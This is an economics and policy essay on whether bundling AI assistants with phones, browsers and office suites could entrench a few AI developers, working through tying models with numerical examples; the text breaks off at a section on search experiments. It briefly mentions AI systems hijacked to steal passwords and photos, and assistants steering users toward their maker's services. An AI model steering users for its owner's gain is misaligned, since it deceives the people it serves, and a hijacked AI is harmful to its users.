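# Could Bundling AI Assistants with Phones, Browsers and Office Software Entrench a Few Developers?

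## AI assistants, the products they come with, and what entrenchment would mean

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational product that takes typed or spoken requests in ordinary language and answers them, drafts text or, increasingly, carries out tasks in other programs. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude reached most of their users through websites and apps that people sought out. Other assistants came with products people already had: Google's Gemini with Android phones, Microsoft's Copilot with Windows and Office, Meta AI with WhatsApp, and Apple's rebuilt Siri with the iPhone software of September 2026.

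Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple are platform owners, meaning each controls a product through which people reach other software, such as an operating system, a browser, a messaging app or an office suite. Billions of people use these products, so a platform owner can offer a new assistant to a huge number of them with one software update, which an independent developer cannot do. Competition authorities worry that this advantage could come to matter more than an assistant's quality. Because some platform owners, Google above all, also train some of the most capable AI models, the concern extends to who gets to build advanced AI.

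Lawyers and economists distinguish bundling from tying. Bundling means supplying products together, such as a burger, fries and a drink sold as one meal, whether or not people can also get them separately. Tying is stricter because the supplier provides one product only if the customer also takes another, as when a cinema refuses to sell a ticket without popcorn. The ticket, which the customer needs, is the tying product, and the popcorn is the tied product. In WhatsApp's case, the messaging app would be the tying product and Meta AI the tied product, even though both are free to users.

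Plenty of bundling is harmless and lawful. According to *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, an authority bringing a European-style tying case must show that the two products are distinct, that the firm dominates the market for the tying product, that users have no real way to get that product alone, and that the arrangement could exclude rivals.

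### What comes with what in late 2026

Google has gone furthest on phones. Saying "Hey Google" or holding down the power button now opens Gemini instead of the older Google Assistant, Android Authority reported, and the change carries over to paired watches and headphones. In January 2026, heise online's *Google Assistant* described Gemini as the new default on phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, OnePlus and Motorola. Google first planned to retire the old Assistant by the end of 2025, then moved the work into 2026, as 9to5Google's *Gemini will replace Google Assistant on Android in 2026* (2025) reported. heise online expected the option to switch back to disappear in March. *Google Assistant Is Retiring* (2026), a blog post that relays Android Authority's reporting, gives September 4, 2026 as the start of the final changeover, with no way back once a phone has switched. The change replaces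 one Google product with another, so it does not directly shut out any rival, but it shows how a platform owner can move a very large number of people to a new assistant they did not choose.

Google has also built generative AI into Gmail, Google Docs and its search engine, and Gemini into the Chrome browser. Microsoft has built Copilot into Windows and the Office programs it sells by subscription as Microsoft 365.

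Meta put its assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. In WhatsApp it sits in the search bar, so people see it when they look for an old message. According to ICLE, when Italy's competition authority opened a case in July 2025, it noted that users could start a chat with a competing AI service but could not remove Meta AI from the screen.

Apple's arrangement is the most complicated of the four. The new version of Siri, which Apple calls Siri AI, arrived as a beta with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026 (Engadget, *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026), and Apple added languages on October 26. Users open it with the iPhone's side button or by swiping down from the top of the screen. It can search their messages, emails and photos, answer questions about whatever is on the screen, and act inside apps (Apple, 2026). In a joint statement of January 2026, Google and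 Apple announced a multi-year collaboration under which Apple bases its models on Google's Gemini.

People can also reach other companies' assistants through Siri, but with more effort. Apple's December 2025 notice, *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, describes the ChatGPT extension as off by default. In that older setup, once a user turned the extension on, Siri could offer to pass along a question that ChatGPT might handle well, and the user could turn off the confirmation step. With Siri AI, according to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, the user has to ask for ChatGPT explicitly and cannot turn off confirmation. The separate Siri app opens on Siri and has a quick switch to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*).

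Apple may give rival assistants more access to the iPhone. AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) reported code in test versions of iOS 27 that would let users replace Siri AI with an alternative, though such code is not always released. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri-Unterbau*, traced the discovery to an independent developer and added that the interfaces were private, so outside companies could not yet use them.

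### Five practices that go under one name

People tend to use "bundling" for at least five ways a platform owner can favor its own assistant, some of which hurt rivals much more than others.

A preinstalled assistant is already on the device when the customer buys it. Preinstallation alone is fairly mild, since a phone can come with several assistants and the customer may be able to download a rival easily.

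A default is the option people use unless they change it. Even a phone with three assistants has only one power button. Anita Srinivasan wrote on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that a button press or wake word selects a service before the user has compared any, and argued that regulators should therefore make sure people can easily reassign the trigger. A blunter remedy is a choice screen, a prompt that makes the user pick among rival products.

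An exclusive contract bars a distributor from carrying competing products, as when a stadium agrees to sell only one company's cola. In 2025 a US court restricted Google from making exclusive default contracts for its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, as Srinivasan noted. Apple's Gemini deal with Google is apparently not exclusive. In *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech's Antitrust Catch-22* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Madhavi Singh of Yale Law School finds this little reassurance, because Apple's old search deal with Google also left users free to switch and almost none did. Singh concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since Safari was a main way to reach the web, while most people still reach AI through separate apps or a browser.

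When the price of a software suite includes an assistant, customers have already paid for it, so a rival has to be good enough to make them pay for a second one. Suppose an office pays $30 a month per worker for software that includes an assistant, and a rival assistant costs $20. The rival then has to be worth $20 a month more than the assistant the office already has, which is harder than being worth $20 to an office that has none. Apple does something similar with usage limits. It caps daily use of some AI features that need large server models, such as image generation, and raises the caps for people on most plans of iCloud+, its paid subscription (Apple, 2026).

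Finally, a platform owner can reserve system functions for its own products. Interoperability means giving rivals access to the same functions. An assistant that cannot read the screen, search the mailbox or press buttons in other apps is less useful on that phone, however good its underlying model. Meta's business terms of October 2025 went further and barred companies whose main service is an AI assistant from using WhatsApp's tools for businesses.

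Apple has a serious argument for holding back. The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets interoperability duties for the largest platforms, and in June 2026 Apple announced that, because of the Act, Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with iOS 27. Apple argues in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that regulators' reading of the law would oblige it to let any assistant read and send messages, make purchases and act in any app. Researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to give other assistants the same features safely, and asked for 18 months to phase it in. According to Apple, the European Commission refused. The danger is real, but it applies to any assistant with such powers, including Apple's. The dispute is largely over who decides whether the safeguards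 are good enough, and Apple is an awkward judge of that because it has a competing product.

### The assistant, the model and the developer

When people say that "Google" or "Microsoft" is winning in AI, they may mean the assistant, the model behind it, or the developer that trained the model. The assistant is the product with a name and a button, and the model is the trained system that produces its answers. A frontier developer is a firm that trains models at or near the best capability available. A company that offers an assistant may train its own models or use models from other developers.

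| Assistant | Where people meet it | Who trains the model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Android, Chrome, Gmail, Google Docs | Google |
| Copilot | Windows, Microsoft 365 | Microsoft and outside developers, OpenAI among them |
| Meta AI | WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram | Meta |
| Siri AI | iPhone, iPad, Mac | Apple, building on Google's Gemini |
| ChatGPT | Its own apps and website; an optional extension in Siri | OpenAI |

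Google holds all three layers. Microsoft relied heavily on OpenAI for the first version of Copilot and has since added its own and other firms' models. For some years, Microsoft's hold on office software therefore helped OpenAI, a frontier developer with no office software of its own, reach users. Apple owns the phone and the assistant but gets much of the rest from others. Apple says its models are "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models," and The Decoder (2026) reported that Siri uses Nvidia's chips for complex queries.

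This matters because companies bundle assistants, while fears about frontier AI concern the developers. An iPhone owner can use Siri AI, which was built with Google's help, without opening the Gemini app or using a Google account. Apple's models run on the device or on servers under a system it calls Private Cloud Compute, and Apple promises that neither it nor anyone else can access the personal data in those requests. If that is true, Google gains a customer and perhaps some prestige, but no conversations to learn from.

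Singh sees a danger in the same arrangement. If Apple can get a good model from Google, it has less reason to build one or to back a competitor, and iPhone owners may never be able to change the underlying model. A defender would answer that phone buyers don't choose the supplier of the camera lens either. Singh thinks that answer works if a model is a component, but not if it is general infrastructure like a search engine. Apple, as a large buyer with no frontier model of its own, could also become a customer that developers have to keep competing for, but that depends on whether it would switch when the contract runs out.

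### The entrenchment claim, link by link

Entrenchment means a lead that lasts because rivals cannot reach the scale to challenge it, even with a better product. Picture a ferry company whose new competitor has nicer boats but cannot fill enough of them to run a daily timetable, so passengers stay with the old line. Applied to AI, the claim is a chain of four links:

1. Bundling wins use. People end up using the assistant that comes with their phone, browser or office software more than they would if all assistants started level.
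2. Use brings revenue and data.
3. Revenue and data decide who can train frontier models.
4. Rivals fall below the scale they need to stay at the frontier, and cannot climb back.

The claim that bundling increases an assistant's use is a claim about leverage, the use of power in one market to gain an advantage in another. The owner of the only wedding hall in town, for example, has leverage over caterers if he insists on doing the catering. Meta's leverage comes from network effects, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as others use it. People don't want to leave WhatsApp over an unwanted assistant when all their friends are there. But more use of one assistant need not mean less use of another. Many people could multi-home, or use rival products side by side, as someone with two taxi apps does. They might ask Gemini for the weather and Claude for help with a contract.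 Bundling has a stronger effect if people single-home, meaning they stick to one product, or if switching costs are high. Switching costs are the time, money or lost data involved in a move, such as the time it takes to redirect every bill after changing banks. They would make an assistant that has years of a person's history hard to leave.

Developers gain different amounts of revenue and data when people use their models. Italy's authority feared a loop in which conversations on WhatsApp train Meta's model, which then draws more conversations. Based on Apple's description of its privacy design, Siri AI creates no such loop for Google, regardless of what Apple pays for Gemini. ChatGPT inside Siri falls in between, because OpenAI may not train on requests from people who use the extension without an account, but may train on requests from people who sign in, depending on their settings.

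Money and data of this sort may not decide who can train frontier models, because a developer can also raise money from investors who expect customers later. The last step in the argument requires foreclosure, which means denying rivals enough customers or inputs to compete effectively, as when every shop in town agrees to stock only one bakery's bread. A developer that loses millions of phone users is not necessarily foreclosed, because it can still do well by selling to businesses and programmers.

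The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its links. For illustration, if each of the four links had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the whole chain would hold about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). This calculation is crude because a link can hold partly, and because a developer that gets ahead can put a better model into its assistant and go through the chain again. Still, even strong evidence that users stick with defaults supports only one link.

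If bundling entrenched a few developers, customers would lose out on price and choice. Entrenchment would also weaken safety competition, in which developers gain or lose customers, staff or capital depending on how safe their systems are, as carmakers do when buyers look up crash-test ratings. Customers with no alternative cannot reward a safer developer. But a firm with a secure lead may feel less pressure to rush, so the effect on safety could go either way.

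ICLE argues the opposite, that putting an assistant into a phone or a word processor is ordinary product improvement. Integration saves people from switching between programs, makes the parts work better together, and can lower prices, because one firm adds one profit margin where two firms would each add their own. It may also be the best way to put pressure on the leading assistant developer, which has been OpenAI, a company that started with no phone, browser or office suite. Judge Amit Mehta used similar reasoning in the US search case when he refused to forbid Google from favoring Gemini in Chrome, saying the court would not "hobble Google's competitiveness" by banning what its AI rivals were all doing. ICLE adds that Meta AI stayed tiny despite being built into WhatsApp, and that investors have kept funding new developers.

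Those are good points against the first and third links. Singh replies that a market can look competitive until a default has taken effect, and that by the time the harm is clear enough to prove in court, it is hard to undo. ICLE grants that waiting has risks but thinks acting early does too. ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic has been falling as Gemini's grows, which ICLE treats as proof of how quickly leadership can change. But that is also roughly what we would expect to see if the first link were true.

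## Economic models of tying: when it pays and when it shuts out rivals

Traffic shares alone cannot show whether Gemini is gaining on ChatGPT through quality or placement, so it helps to ask whether a platform owner makes money by forcing its assistant on people who would prefer another. If it loses money that way, it probably bundles because customers like the package, but if it profits, there is more reason to worry. Economists have argued about this since the 1950s, and the answer depends on a few conditions that vary by product.

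### One monopoly, one profit

From 1922 until the 1970s, US courts assumed that tying was harmful and repeatedly condemned it, as when salt was tied to salt-canning machines. Eliana Garcés, an official at the European Commission, finds little explanation in those judgments of how a tie would drive out competitors (Garcés (2012), in *An Introduction to Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion by M.D. Whinston*). Economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago replied that a monopolist would usually have no reason to try to drive out competitors this way, because it would not be profitable.

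Suppose an office suite has no real competitor and everyone values it at $10 a month. Its owner also makes an assistant that people value at $4 a month, and a rival makes a better one that they value at $5. For simplicity, assume that neither company has any costs, each person uses only one assistant, and the suite and the assistants don't make each other more useful.

If the owner sells the two products separately, it charges $10 for the suite. Price competition drives the price of its assistant to zero and the rival's to $1, the value of the rival's extra quality. The owner earns $10 per user, all from the suite.

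Now suppose the owner sells the suite only together with its own assistant. Customers can still refuse the bundle and take the rival's assistant alone, and the rival will cut its price to zero to keep them. That option is worth $5 to them, so they will pay at most $9 for the bundle, which is worth $14. The owner takes over the assistant market but is $1 a month worse off per user, because it has to compensate customers for accepting the weaker assistant.

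The argument also covers products that people use together. *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) quotes an example that the legal scholar Richard Posner gave in 1976. A customer will pay $1 for a computation that takes one second of computer time and ten punch cards. Cards cost a cent each on the open market, so the computer's owner can charge 90 cents for the computer time. If the owner makes customers buy its own cards at 10 cents each, the cards cost the full dollar and the computer time has to be free. The owner's profit is 90 cents either way.

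The arithmetic is right. Later economists went after the assumptions behind it.

### Committing to a tie

Chicago School writers assumed that the tied product came from a competitive industry without fixed costs, so the monopolist could not change which firms were in the market. Michael Whinston dropped that assumption in a 1990 journal article. Suppose the rival must spend a fixed amount on research, equal to 50 cents a month for each person in the market. It covers that cost when it sells its assistant for $1, but it cannot do so against the $9 bundle, because it sells nothing at any price. If it leaves, customers have no other assistant to choose, and the owner can charge the full $14.

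But while the rival stays in the market, the owner earns only $9 by tying, less than the $10 it would earn by selling separately. A rival that knows this can wait for the owner to give up. The plan works only if the owner cannot easily go back to selling separately, a condition economists call commitment.

Companies usually commit to a tie through product design. Whinston mentions accusations that IBM put extra memory into its central processors to shut out makers of compatible memory, and that Kodak designed a new camera and film in a format that rivals' products did not fit. A sales policy is easier to reverse. A New Orleans publisher that required advertisers in its morning paper to buy space in its evening paper too could have dropped the requirement the next day. A company that has committed to tying its assistant to its office suite also competes harder, because it loses the suite revenue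 as well when a customer refuses the assistant.

Committing to the tie matters less if the rival depends on investors who may stop funding it after poor results. In one extension of the model, the rival may have to close if its first-period profits fall below some level. The more likely this is, the more attractive the tie becomes, even for an owner that could undo it. Frontier developers raise much of their money from outsiders, so this version may fit them better than the basic model.

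In the office example, the tie leaves users worse off. They paid $11 for products worth $15 to them before the tie, and they pay $14 for products worth $14 after the rival leaves. Total surplus, the products' value to users minus the cost of supplying them, falls from $14.50 to $14 per user. But Whinston found that, in general, tying can raise or lower total surplus, because the rival's exit also eliminates its fixed costs.

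A tie can also raise a rival's profits if many customers care little for the tying product and switch to the rival rather than take both. Posner's conclusion mostly holds for products that people can only use together. If every use of the second product requires the monopolist's, the monopolist earns more when a good rival also sells the second product, because customers will then pay more for the essential product. Whinston found exceptions when a weaker alternative to the monopolist's product exists and when the second product has some use without it. The second exception applies to assistants, since someone can use ChatGPT on a laptop without owning an iPhone.

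### Tying to protect the original product

The discussion so far has assumed that the office suite itself is safe from competition. Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman's *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (2002) examines the threat from a rival that starts with the secondary product and later moves into the main one.

Suppose the rival must spend $1.50 per user to launch its assistant and can earn $1 per user in each of two years, which makes launching worthwhile. If the owner ties in the first year, the rival loses that year's $1, can no longer recover its launch costs, and never launches. It therefore can't build its own office suite in the second year, so the owner has given up $1 to protect $10. These figures simplify the published model, which deals with products that people use together and in which network effects can play the same role as launch costs.

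Carlton and Waldman had Microsoft's browser in mind, because a successful browser from another firm might have grown into a substitute for Windows. In *Tying, Upgrades, and Switching Costs in Durable-Goods Markets* (2005), they say that this explanation does not fit most of the other programs Microsoft added to Windows.

Jay Pil Choi and Christodoulos Stefanadis reached a similar result in 2001 with a model of research spending. Two separate firms each try to invent a replacement for one half of a monopolist's system. Without a tie, a firm that succeeds can sell its half for use with the monopolist's other half. With a tie, neither firm can sell anything unless both succeed. If each has a 50% chance of success, the tie cuts each firm's chance of earning anything from 50% to 25%. Both firms therefore spend less on research, and the monopolist is less likely to face a complete competing system.

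A monopolist may gain from tying even if it cannot stop a competitor from entering its main market. *Tying in Evolving Industries, When Future Entry Cannot be Deterred* (Fumagalli and Motta, 2019) shows that if tying leaves a firm as the only supplier of the secondary product, the firm can charge more for it when a better version of the main product arrives, and so take part of the newcomer's gains. The strategy works less well if one company plans to enter both markets, because that company will accept early losses on one product for the sake of the other. It also works less well the more people use competing products side by side.

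An AI assistant could threaten the platform it runs on more than a media player ever did, because someone who can ask it to find a flight, write to a colleague and pay a bill has less need for a search engine or separate apps. Google has the most obvious business to protect. But the motive to protect a business leads to exclusion only if a rival needs the platform owner's customers to get started, and ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users without them. The concern therefore applies more to a new assistant developer, or to a new kind of assistant that has to act inside other apps, than to OpenAI.

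### When prices cannot fall below zero

Most people pay nothing for an assistant, which undermines a different part of the Chicago argument. *A Leverage Theory of Tying in Two-Sided Markets with Non-Negative Price Constraints* (Choi and Jeon 2019; journal version 2021) studies a tied product that earns money from someone other than its user, such as an advertiser. We can extend the earlier example, with an office suite worth $10 and assistants worth $4 and $5, by assuming that each user also brings the assistant's maker $3 a month in advertising or useful data.

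When the products are sold separately, the rival still charges $1 but now collects $4 per user in total. The suite's owner would pay people to switch, since each is worth $3 to it, but it cannot set a price below zero, so it still earns $10. With the tie, the rival cuts its price to zero and cannot go lower. The bundle sells for $9 and brings in another $3, for a total of $12, so tying is now profitable.

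The result depends entirely on the price floor. If the rival could pay its users, it would offer up to $3, and its assistant would be worth $8 to a customer. The bundle would then sell for only $6, and the owner would again earn $9, including the $3 of advertising revenue.

The punch-card argument also fails under the price floor. With the same numbers, in Choi and Jeon's version for products that work only together, the owner earns between $14 and $15 without a tie, while the rival keeps the $3 of advertising revenue. With a tie, the owner earns $17.

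A price floor of zero seems realistic for AI assistants. Choi and Jeon point out that a search engine that paid people to search would attract idle and automated searches, which advertisers do not want. Credit card companies can pay cashback because every payment follows a real purchase. Assistants look more like search, because a developer that paid people per question would attract programs that ask questions all day, and would have to pay for the computing too.

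A rival can still get around the price floor. It can raise its free usage limits or give away a better model, which costs it money and benefits users much as a payment would. It could tie its assistant to another product that the same people already pay for. It can also pay phone makers to install its assistant, because it is easier to check what another company does for the money than what millions of users do. On phones, the floor therefore constrains rivals less than it seems to when one considers only payments to users.

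#### Adding the cost of running an assistant

Choi and Jeon set production costs at zero and note that their results hold as long as costs are not too high, which they expect of digital goods. AI assistants fit that assumption less well, because every answer takes computing power. Let c be the monthly cost of serving one user, the same for both firms. The tie then earns 9 + 3 − c, which beats the $10 from separate sale only if 3 − c is greater than 1, meaning that the revenue from each user, minus the cost of serving them, exceeds the quality gap between the two assistants. If c is above $3, neither firm wants to give its assistant away, so the price floor has no effect and the tie earns $9 again.

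Multi-homing weakens the tie further. In an extension of the model, some people find it easy enough to add the rival's free assistant to the bundle and use that instead. The owner still has to sell the bundle at $9 but earns advertising only from those who stay with its own assistant. Combining this with running costs gives the owner's monthly profit per user under the tie, to compare with $10 from separate sale:

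| Monthly cost of serving a user | Everyone uses the owner's assistant | Half use the rival's instead |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12.00 | $10.50 |
| $1 | $11.00 | $10.00 |
| $2 | $10.00 | $9.50 |
| $2.50 | $9.50 | $9.25 |

A tie that looks very profitable for a media player or a map can lose money for an assistant, at least if the owner's assistant is clearly worse than its rivals. A smaller quality gap makes the tie easier to profit from and less harmful to the people who end up with the owner's assistant.

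Surprisingly, tying leaves users better off in the basic version of the model. Before tying, they pay $11 for products worth $15, a surplus of $4. With tying, they pay $9 for a bundle worth $14, a surplus of $5. They gain because the rival's price falls from $1 to zero. Many AI assistants are already free, and Choi and Jeon warn that the gain disappears if the rival was free before tying.

Tying is more easily profitable when the tying product is also free. Suppose someone would pay $10 a month for WhatsApp but gets it for nothing. Meta does not have to offer them a discount to accept a weaker assistant, because the app is already worth far more to them than they pay for it. In principle, the tie is then profitable whenever an assistant's user brings in more than the cost of serving them. But people can use WhatsApp without giving up ChatGPT, so Meta earns only on those who do not bother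 to open another app.

### Network effects and the keenest customers

*Tying with Network Effects* (Choi, Jeon and Whinston, 2025), published in the American Economic Review in January 2026, presents a newer model that does not depend on advertising, commitment or a rival going out of business. The paper discloses that Whinston testified for the US Department of Justice in its case against Google.

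Suppose one office worker values the suite at $17 a month and a colleague values it at $10. The owner has to charge both the same price, so it charges $10 and earns $20, which is more than the $17 it could earn by selling only to the first worker. That worker would have paid $7 more, and the owner will make use of this difference.

The assistants are worth $4 and $5 as before, but now each colleague gets another $3 of value from an assistant if the other colleague uses it too, perhaps because they can share projects. If the assistants are sold separately, both colleagues buy the rival's for $1.

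Then the owner offers only the bundle, at $12. The bundle is least attractive to the keener colleague if the other colleague picks the rival's assistant and the rival gives it away. Even then, she would gain 17 + 4 − 12 = $9 from the bundle and 5 + 3 = $8 from the rival's assistant, so she buys the bundle whatever her colleague does.

Her colleague can work out that she will choose the bundle. He would then have nobody to share projects with on the rival's assistant, so it would be worth only $5 to him even if it were free. The bundle also gives him $5 (10 + 4 + 3 − 12), so he would buy it if its price were a cent lower.

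The owner now earns $24 instead of $20, and the rival loses the $2 it used to make. The two colleagues together keep $17 of value instead of $21. Total surplus drops from $43 to $41 because each colleague now uses an assistant worth $1 less to them.

The owner has turned one customer's attachment to the suite into a ready-made user base for the assistant. This works only if customers value the suite differently. If both valued it at $10, neither would pay more than $10 for the bundle without knowing that the other would buy it too, so the owner would have no assured first user. The network benefit must also exceed the quality gap. If sharing projects were worth only 50 cents, the less keen colleague would pay at most $9.50 for the bundle, and the owner would earn more by selling the products separately.

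Tying does not always reduce total surplus. If the suite's price had kept some people from buying it, tying can lead the owner to sell more suites, because each extra customer makes its assistant more attractive. The gain from those extra sales can outweigh the loss from the weaker assistant.

#### What happens when people use both

In a version with a large population, the paper also allows a share of users to use both assistants at no extra effort. The owner's gain from tying is then the network benefit multiplied by the share of people who use only one assistant. With a network benefit of $3, a quality gap of $1 and 60% of people using both, the tie adds $1.20 per user, compared with $2 if nobody used both. If everybody can use both, the tie adds nothing.

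Some multi-homing can help the owner, though. Suppose the network benefit is only $1.50. Without multi-homing, the tie adds 50 cents per user. With 60% of people using both products, it adds 60 cents, because the rival does not cut its price. It makes a steady profit from the people who use both and gives up on the rest. Choi and colleagues show that consumers are then worse off than if everyone had used only one product. A tie can therefore do harm even when people have two assistants on their phones.

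The paper applies the model to Teams, the workplace chat and meetings program that Microsoft sold with Office. Colleagues need to be on the same chat program. Microsoft offered only a few price tiers, so many customers valued Office at more than its price. The paper also suggests that large companies with their own IT departments can easily run a second program. If so, a tie like this mainly affects small businesses and individuals.

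### Switching costs and upgrades

Suppose the benefit comes from the two years of files and questions the assistant already holds for the user, rather than from colleagues.

Choi and Jeon work through this too. The example here keeps the original numbers, with no advertising, and adds a second year in which switching assistants costs a user $3. If the products are sold separately, the rival wins users in the first year and keeps them in the second, and the owner earns $10 each year. If the owner ties the products, it sells the bundle for $9 in the first year. In the second year, a user who left would gain only $2 from the rival's free assistant, its $5 value less the $3 switching cost, so the owner can charge $12 and still keep them. Over two years it earns $21 instead of $20.

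If both years count equally, the tie pays whenever the switching cost is more than twice the quality gap. The model also assumes that users do not look ahead. Users who expected the $12 would want a bigger first-year discount or would avoid the bundle.

Carlton and Waldman show that upgrades can make tying worthwhile even when the tying product is essential, a case in which Whinston found it would not be. They consider durable software that people buy once and upgrade later. If a rival sells the first version, it also sells the upgrade, and the monopolist cannot collect that later profit through its initial price. The monopolist therefore ties so that it can sell the upgrades itself. Renting removes this motive because the monopolist can raise its price when the upgrade arrives. Microsoft 365 is a subscription, which is close to renting, so upgrades alone do not explain a tie there. With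 switching costs, however, the motive returns even for rented software.

These results hold only for ties that customers cannot undo. If users can add the rival's product, tying is no different from giving the second product away. Most assistants on phones and computers are tied in this looser way. Every iPhone comes with Siri, for example, but its owner can also install ChatGPT.

### Slowing rivals down and steering users

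A firm that controls something its rivals depend on can disadvantage them without tying anything. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a company that rents out its AI model to other firms' apps and also sells its own app. The company can give the other apps slower responses, tighter limits or fewer features.

Slowing a rival's app can lose the company money. Suppose the company earns $2 a month for each person who uses another firm's app, which runs on the company's model, and $6 for each person who uses its own app. The other firm's app has 100 users. If the company slows it and ten of them switch to the company's app, the company gains $4 a month from each, or $40 in total. But the other firm may respond by moving some of its remaining users to a different model supplier, and the company loses $2 a month for each one. If the other firm moves more than 20, the company loses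 money overall.

Besanson's condition for when it pays has the same two sides:

α · m · S · (1 − S + s) > p · ρ · η / q

On the left, α is the share of an app's quality that comes from the model, m is the company's margin on its own app, S is that app's market share and s is the market share of each competing app. On the right, p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a competing app enters the market, q is the quality of the service that app gets, and η is how strongly ρ depends on q. Companies that make a lot on their own app and little on access have the most to gain, while those whose customers can leave easily have the least.

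The paper also estimates the resulting quality gap for real companies, on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Besanson sets several inputs by judgment and calls the result a comparison of risks, not a measurement. With the paper's own values for Google, however, its formula gives a gap of at most about 0.08, whatever market shares one assumes, which is less than a third of the reported number. The direction of each effect is more believable than its size.

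The model also has only one supplier, whereas app makers in 2026 can choose among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several open-weight models. Besanson accepts that software which sends requests to whichever supplier is best would weaken the incentive. The incentive is strongest when an app depends on features specific to one AI model. In a two-period version, the supplier treats app makers well until they have built their products around its AI model, then lets the service get worse, stopping just short of the point where they would leave.

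An assistant can steer users toward any service its maker owns, because it picks which service to call when someone asks it to book a hotel or find a lawyer. In the model, the assistant favors its maker's service more when doing so is more profitable, when users pay less attention, and when outsiders have more difficulty checking. Checking is hard because almost nobody can see which options an assistant passed over.

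A supplier can also keep its best model for a few chosen customers. Besanson gives the example of Anthropic, which in April 2026 limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, to about a dozen partners while selling the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone. Holding back a dangerous model can be good for society, as the paper acknowledges, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether the supplier is being cautious or favoring certain customers.

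Slow service is also hard to judge, because a company's own app may respond faster if it runs in the same data center as the model. In their policy essay *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) propose repeated tests that compare services in the same region and under the same load. They would flag a gap of more than about 15% in the slowest responses if it lasts a week without a documented reason.

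Owners of phone systems face a different trade-off from the one in the model. They generally do not charge rival assistants per request for reading the screen or opening an app, so they would lose little access revenue by refusing. They might still allow access because good rival assistants make the phone worth more. Apple can collect some of that value in the price of an iPhone, but this is harder for Google, which mostly does not sell the phones that run Android.

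### Reasons to bundle that have nothing to do with rivals

Firms without a monopoly routinely bundle products, so shutting out rivals cannot be the usual reason. Making and distributing two products together can cost less than doing so separately. A package also saves customers from comparing options they do not care about. A manufacturer that supplies both parts also avoids blame for another company's failure, which matters for an assistant that can send emails in its user's name. Garcés adds metering, where a firm ties its product to a supply that people use up, such as printer ink, so that heavy users pay more.

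Bundling can also let a firm charge customers closer to what they would pay. Suppose one customer values an office suite at $9 a month and an assistant at $3, and another values the suite at $3 and the assistant at $9. If the firm sells the products separately, it earns most by charging $9 for each, so each customer buys one and the firm makes $18. Both customers would pay $12 for the bundle, so selling it at that price makes the firm $24. No rival is involved, and both customers get both products.

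The gain from bundling an assistant shrinks if the firm pays to serve people who hardly value it. If the assistant costs $4 a month to run for each user, serving the customer who values it at $3 costs more than it is worth to them. Garcés notes that this kind of price discrimination need not leave customers better off. It is still profitable even if no rival leaves the market.

Bundling for these reasons can still hurt competitors. Whinston found cases in which a monopolist bundles only because it suits its own pricing, yet a rival loses so many sales that it stays out of the market. A platform owner's intentions are therefore not enough to show whether its bundling shuts out rivals. A gain in convenience doesn't rule out a strategic motive either, since a firm can want both the convenience and the rival's customers.

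### Do assistants meet the conditions?

Consumer assistants fit Choi and Jeon's model well on price. By Besanson's figures, ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers in February 2026, so roughly 17 in 18 users paid nothing. In offices, by contrast, Copilot is a paid extra, and Microsoft had sold 15 million Copilot seats to its Microsoft 365 customers, who have 450 million seats. A rival that charges money can cut its price, so the Chicago argument applies. Making every customer take Copilot would cost Microsoft money unless Copilot is at least as good as what they would otherwise choose.

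Running costs weaken the motive to tie. Apple's daily caps on image generation suggest that heavy use is expensive enough to ration. A platform owner that loses money on each free user has little reason to want more of them, unless it expects to earn from them later. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses, so they can perhaps earn more from a free user than a developer that relies on subscriptions. That would make a tie more profitable for them than in the example, where both firms earn the same $3.

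Network effects are probably too weak for the office example to carry over to ordinary chat, since people can use Claude whether or not their friends do. Shared workspaces create some network effects, as do tools that outside developers build for the most popular assistant. There may also be an indirect network effect if an assistant improves as more people use it. Choi and colleagues treat search engines this way, because more queries lead to better results. Whether AI models also improve with use is a separate empirical question. If they don't, Choi and colleagues' model applies poorly to consumer assistants and better to workplace products like Teams.

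Whinston's original mechanism works only if the tie is hard to undo and the rival needs the customers it loses. It is less clear that the first condition holds for AI assistants. Microsoft took Teams out of its office packages in Europe in October 2023, a few months after the European Commission opened an investigation, and did the same worldwide in April 2024. An assistant in a side panel could be unbundled in the same way, but one that replaces the search bar, the power button and the way apps communicate would be much harder to remove. On the second condition, rivals certainly have large fixed costs to cover, since training a frontier model costs a great deal however many people use it. But they may not need the phone users they would lose, because they also sell to businesses and programmers.

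Multi-homing, or using competing products side by side, affects nearly all of the models. In most cases the user can add a rival assistant in a minute, for free, so the tie amounts to a free product in a good position. Its effect then depends on how much people mind the extra step. Choi and Jeon list limited screen space, limited storage and "purely psychological default bias" as possible drawbacks of using a second product. In their example, people add the rival's assistant if avoiding the bother is worth less to them than the $1 of extra quality. The owner of the suite earns little from the tie if nearly everyone does this, but if habit or inattention makes the bother feel like more than $1 a month to most people, the owner keeps them with a worse product.

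## Experiments on defaults and choice screens

Most measurements so far of how much people mind the extra step of adding a rival concern web search, where Google has about 90% of the market and regulators have already tried several remedies. In the fullest experiment, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026) paid Americans to change search engines and then tracked what they did for two months.

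### Paying people to leave Google

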